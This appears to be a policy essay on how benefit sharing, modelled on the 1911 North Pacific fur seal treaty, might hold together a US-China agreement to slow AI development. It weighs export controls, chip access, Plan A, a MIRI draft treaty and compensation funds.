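North Pacific fur seals spend most of the year at sea and come ashore on a few islands to breed. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which belonged to the United States. On land, hunters could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because a few large males father most of the pups. At sea, Canadian and Japanese crews shot any seal that surfaced, including nursing mothers whose pups then starved, and many of the bodies sank. Each skin taken at sea therefore reduced the herd far more than one taken on land.

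The United States first tried force, seizing Canadian ships in the 1880s, but international arbitrators ruled against it in 1893. In 1897 it signed a convention with Japan and Russia that could not take effect without Britain. Britain refused to join, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

The 1911 *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* banned sealing at sea across the North Pacific and divided the skins from each country's islands.

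| Skins taken on | Owner keeps | Others receive |
|---|---|---|
| American islands | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Russian islands | 70% | Canada 15%, Japan 15% |
| Japanese islands | 70% | United States 10%, Canada 10%, Russia 10% |

Years of hunting had left few seals to share. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each as soon as the treaty took effect, and could recover the money by keeping some of the skins it later owed them. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year. If it stopped all commercial killing so that the herd could recover, it owed each of them $10,000 a year instead, unless the herd fell below 100,000. Without these minimums, the United States, which owned the herd, might have cut Canada's and Japan's shares to nothing in the name of conservation.

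The bargain held because all three countries were better off with the treaty, as some invented figures illustrate. Under the treaty, nobody hunts at sea and the American herd yields skins worth 100 a year, of which the United States keeps 70 and Canada and Japan get 15 each. Without it, everyone hunts at sea and the herd shrinks until the United States earns 30 a year and the other two earn 8 each.

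Japan might still have earned 20 for a year or two by hunting while the others held back. But the members closed their ports to sealing ships and banned imports of skins from seals caught at sea, which shut poachers out of London, the main market. They could also seize one another's ships for hunting seals at sea. After the first 14 years, any member could end the treaty for everyone with a year's notice, so a country that left could not expect the others to keep sparing the seals.

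The herd grew from about 216,000 seals in 1912 to well over a million by 1940, according to American counts. This increased the number of skins Japan received, but Japan complained that the seals were also doing more damage to its fisheries. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1940, and the treaty lapsed in 1941. The *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* restored the ban on sealing at sea in 1957.

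A similar share in the gains from AI would give each member something to lose every year by leaving. But a country might gain far more by breaking an AI agreement than poachers did by hunting seals. Poachers gained some skins, and the other countries had years to respond, whereas a country that secretly built much more capable AI might gain a military advantage before anyone else could react. Shares would help to hold an AI agreement together, but it would have to rely more on inspections than the seal agreement did.

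### What China might accept

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. China is the closest rival, and American export controls limit the chips it can buy.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes lifting those controls in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the development of better AI, and the United States would open the world's chip supply to China on equal terms.

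The article responds to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants to hold China back by tightening export controls, cracking down on companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and improving security at American labs. At the same time, he would offer China a deal under which both countries would test models before release, limit the speed of self-improvement, and be able to pause together if the risks grow too high.

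LawAI argues that export controls on chips undermine efforts to reach a deal with China. Even when short of chips, China can hope to catch up by finding more efficient algorithms, and AI can help with the search. A ban on that research would take away its best chance while leaving the United States with more chips. LawAI therefore considers a deal with continued export controls strictly worse for China than no deal.

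That goes too far, because the ban would also bind American developers, and China too would benefit from a safer race. Whether China would accept depends on how dangerous its leaders think the race is. In a hypothetical example, they value catching up with the United States at 100, staying behind at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. They think the risk of catastrophe would be 5% with a deal. The first column of figures below assumes no catastrophe.

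| | Chance of drawing level | Value to China if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe | Value if racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 30% | 33 | 22 |
| Slowdown with export controls | 10% | 27 | 27 |
| Slowdown with equal access to chips | 60% | 65 | 65 |

The leaders accept a slowdown that leaves the controls in place only if they think racing carries a risk above about 40%. They would refuse it at 25% but accept it at 50%, in which case the United States has no need to offer chips.

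Chinese leaders may be well below that level. A former State Department arms-control expert, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, judges that China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety, although its government has long wanted to discuss the subject. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing in their AI talks that September.

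LawAI concedes that without export controls Chinese developers could quickly catch up and might even take the lead. It argues that a deal would probably require parity anyway, because neither country would let the other get far ahead. It cites as precedent the series of agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals to roughly equal numbers. But both sides had large arsenals by then, so neither had to give up a clear lead to reach parity, as the United States would have to do in AI.

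Equal access to chips would move the United States and China toward equality only gradually. Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10, the nine-to-one ratio that Parrack describes. If the world makes 40 new units a year and each country buys half, the United States has 110 and China 30 after one year, and 130 and 50 after two. The American advantage falls from nine to one to less than three to one. China would pay full price for the chips, so the American government would give up part of its relative lead but spend no money.

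Spreading the payment over several years also makes it safer, because the United States could allow each year's purchases only after inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping to the limits. The ozone fund similarly checked chemical plants before each instalment. LawAI opposes lifting the controls before a deal, since the promise to lift them is what the United States has to offer. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents proposals from the Institute for Progress, supports a longer American lead partly as leverage in negotiations. Using the lead that way would eventually mean trading some of it away. Anthropic, by contrast, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and treats the lead as something to defend.

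The United States has already sold some access to chips. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), warned that exporting the hardware was "possibly decisive in the AI race".

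Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those orders would bring the American government $15 billion but would not limit Chinese AI research. The United States cannot use chips that China can already buy as payment for a slowdown.

China's government seemed less keen than its companies. FDD reported that the government would limit purchases of some chips and exclude them from its subsidy programmes. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claimed that China did not want the chips at all. The orders suggest otherwise, but a government that is building its own chip industry has reason to put less value on a foreign supply that the seller could cut off again. Guaranteed access over many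 years would be worth more to that government than permission to buy one kind of chip.

### What would compensate the United States

The most detailed proposal for a deal between the two countries is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of the plan's contributors, explains how this would work. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models, but only below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI matches the best human experts and use it for safety work.

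China gains from an enforced tie because it is behind. The United States' gain is less clear. According to the summary, advanced AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. In the plan, economies grow by double- or triple-digit percentages a year, and a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog describes a more modest exchange, in which the United States gives up some of its lead for several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave the agreement.

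Friedman's central objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that Washington would refuse the terms that would attract China. Those terms would give Chinese companies access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. If the plan instead preserved a decisive American advantage, China would see it as containment. Inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but they cannot make the terms acceptable.

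Extra wealth does not compensate a country for losing its position relative to a rival. Suppose being ahead is worth 50 to either country, a tie is worth 25, and being behind is worth nothing. If a slowdown turns a US lead into a tie, the United States loses 25 and China gains 25. If nothing else changes, no payment can work, because China would have to hand over everything it had gained.

Suppose the slowdown also makes each country safer, which is worth 10 to each. The United States still loses 15 overall, and China gains 35. China could pay the United States anything between 15 and 35, and both would be better off. If the added safety is worth 30 to each country, the United States gains 5 without payment.

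So if the United States does not value the safety enough to give up its lead, the payment should come from China. Besides money, China could offer trade concessions, guaranteed supplies of rare earths, whose supply it dominates, or more intrusive inspections of its data centres than of American ones. It could also accept less than full parity. AI Frontiers proposes pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. China would gain less and the United States would lose less than under LawAI's deal.

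Plan A is unlikely to happen, by its authors' own estimates. According to Friedman, they individually put the chance at 3% to 15%, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman would start with narrower commitments, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, including conditional relief from export controls. Smaller steps would also let each government see how much the other values a slowdown before giving up anything it cannot recover.

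An American president would also need support at home. American developers would lose part of their lead over Chinese competitors, and the deal might have to include some of the payments already proposed for these developers.

### Countries that host or want compute

Some smaller countries could also obstruct a slowdown. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Carnegie Endowment says the Gulf states are using their cheap energy and plentiful capital to attract developers. If the United States and China restricted research at home, companies might try to move it to a country outside the agreement.

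Astral Codex Ten considers these countries' consent a courtesy, because none of them alone could do much with AI. Friedman expects them to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions for their own industries. This view is more convincing for Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could slow the supply of chips to everyone. A country that only hosts data centres has less bargaining power. It can keep running the chips it has, but they become obsolete within a few years, and it needs the coalition's permission to buy new ones.

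The United States has used such permission as payment before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that divided countries into tiers for buying AI chips. Cloud companies that wanted a special licence to supply the middle tier had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The Trump administration abandoned the rules that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping tiers, treating partners such as India better, and using chips as leverage in deals with other countries.

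The same month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent others from obtaining American technology through the UAE. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42, an Emirati technology company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

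The United Arab Emirates wanted the chips enough to pay for them, accept conditions and invest in the United States. Its commitments covered security and investment but did not limit how capable the models in its data centres could become. A pacing agreement could add such a limit, for example by allowing new chips to go only to countries that refuse to host developers who exceed it.

Countries that cannot obstruct an agreement may still have a claim to compensation, since they would give up some of the benefits of faster AI progress because of risks created mainly by American and Chinese companies. Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of what AI produces. Astral Codex Ten mentions three kinds in Plan A: data centres on their territory, access to AI models, and a share of the wealth that AI generates.

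| What a country receives | Can the giver stop it? | Effect on the compute that could break the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Only with remote switches or by seizing them | Increases it |
| Use of models hosted elsewhere | Immediately | Little, though serving them takes chips |
| Money | At the next instalment | None, unless the country buys chips |

Model access is the closest equivalent to the seal skins, because a country would receive a share of the output each year and lose it if it left the agreement. But its hospitals and government offices might come to rely on services from foreign companies, and some countries would spend a lot to avoid that.

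States paid in money could choose how to spend it. Under the fur seal treaty, Canada and Japan each received 15% of the skins from the American herd. If Anthropic and OpenAI paid 15% of their revenue, the total would be about $17.6 billion a year at late-2026 rates. Anthropic's payment would exceed its profit, because its adjusted operating margin was 11%. A share of profits would be easier to afford, but the companies could more easily reduce it through accounting. The treaty avoided this problem by dividing the skins themselves, which anyone could count.

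### What one draft treaty offers its members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extreme danger. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit slightly below what some leading models of 2025 needed. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable.

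Members could keep running existing models and could still make and buy chips under supervision. The coalition would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to everyone else. It could also allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues suggest that security benefits and access to AI infrastructure could persuade reluctant countries to join.

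The draft presents the right to keep using chips as an incentive. Countries can already own chips without joining a treaty, so this right is a benefit only because the coalition would cut off outsiders' supplies, and might sabotage or bomb their data centres if they tried to build superintelligence. For most countries, then, the offer resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban more than its fund. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, but the draft offers it no separate payment for that. The two leading countries would also finance the coalition's regular budget.

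The draft contains no payment to chip owners either. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would keep the chips and could run permitted work on them, and large data centres could stay where they were. Someone with a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely. Owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

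Any compensation for owners would therefore depend on each country's laws. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could seize chips if it paid for them, but restricting only their use, as the draft does for large data centres, would probably cost it much less.

A country that wanted to leave would first have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. By contrast, Japan lost only its share of the skins when it left the fur seal treaty. But a government racing for superintelligence would be unlikely to give up the chips it needed, and the draft's commentary notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The commentary suggests stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

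### The trouble with paying in chips

Paying for a slowdown with chips gives the recipient more of the equipment the slowdown is meant to restrain. If the agreement collapses, the recipient can use those chips for the research it promised not to do. In the earlier example of equal access, the two countries' combined compute grows from 100 to 180 units in two years, although the chips are meant only for serving customers.

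The more compute a country has, the less warning others get if it breaks the agreement. A simple estimate of the warning time is T = C / (N × r), where C is the number of calculations needed to train a dangerous model, N is the number of chips and r is the number of calculations each chip does in a day. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, an H100 does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁸ calculations and a country has a million H100s, the warning time is about 116 days.

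| Situation | Chips | Calculations needed | Days to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the slowdown begins | 1 million | 10²⁸ | 117 |
| After the chips have quadrupled | 4 million | 10²⁸ | 29 |
| The same, after two years of better algorithms | 4 million | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 3 |

The last row assumes that better algorithms cut the calculations needed by a factor of three each year, the historical rate cited by Scher and colleagues. A research ban is meant to prevent such progress, but some might continue in secret. The estimate also assumes that the country can use all its chips together efficiently, so the real times would be longer. Still, inspectors who had almost four months to respond at first might have only weeks or days later.

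The draft treaty would therefore let the United States and China cap annual chip production at a level that would replace old chips and allow modest growth. It would also control chip-making machines more strictly than chips, because a factory can keep adding to a country's compute for many years. Destroying existing chips and the means of making more would give much longer warning, perhaps a decade or more, but the world would lose the services those chips provide.

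A production cap makes payment in chips harder. If the world can make only 20 new units a year, every unit promised to China or the Emirates is one that American companies cannot buy. Those companies would want compensation too, or would at least lobby against the deal.

The coalition could reduce the risk of giving a country compute by supplying chips with slow connections between them. These can run finished models for customers but are poor at training new ones, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections. The coalition could also fit chips with licences that expire unless several countries renew them. Scher and his co-authors warn that today's chips have limited security, and estimate that reliable remote controls could take years to develop. Until then, giving a country access to models that run in inspected data centres is safer than giving it chips.

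### Where an ozone-style fund would fit

A fund that pays incremental costs would suit countries whose main expense is complying with the rules. A government might have to find its clusters, move small ones into inspected buildings, install monitoring equipment and train inspectors. These costs are fairly easy to estimate. A cut-off date before negotiations begin would keep countries from buying chips just to be paid to move them.

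The fund could also pay for access to models in countries that could not otherwise afford it, much as the ozone fund pays for training in small countries. Equal voting between donors and recipients could help reassure governments that distrust an agreement led by the United States and China, though each of those two countries would probably want a veto.

A fund like the ozone fund could not settle the terms between the United States and China. A committee can price monitoring equipment from suppliers' quotes, but it has no comparable way to price the lead in AI. China was the ozone fund's largest recipient, but in an AI agreement it would more likely be one of the two main donors and would seek compensation through access to chips and a say in how fast AI develops.
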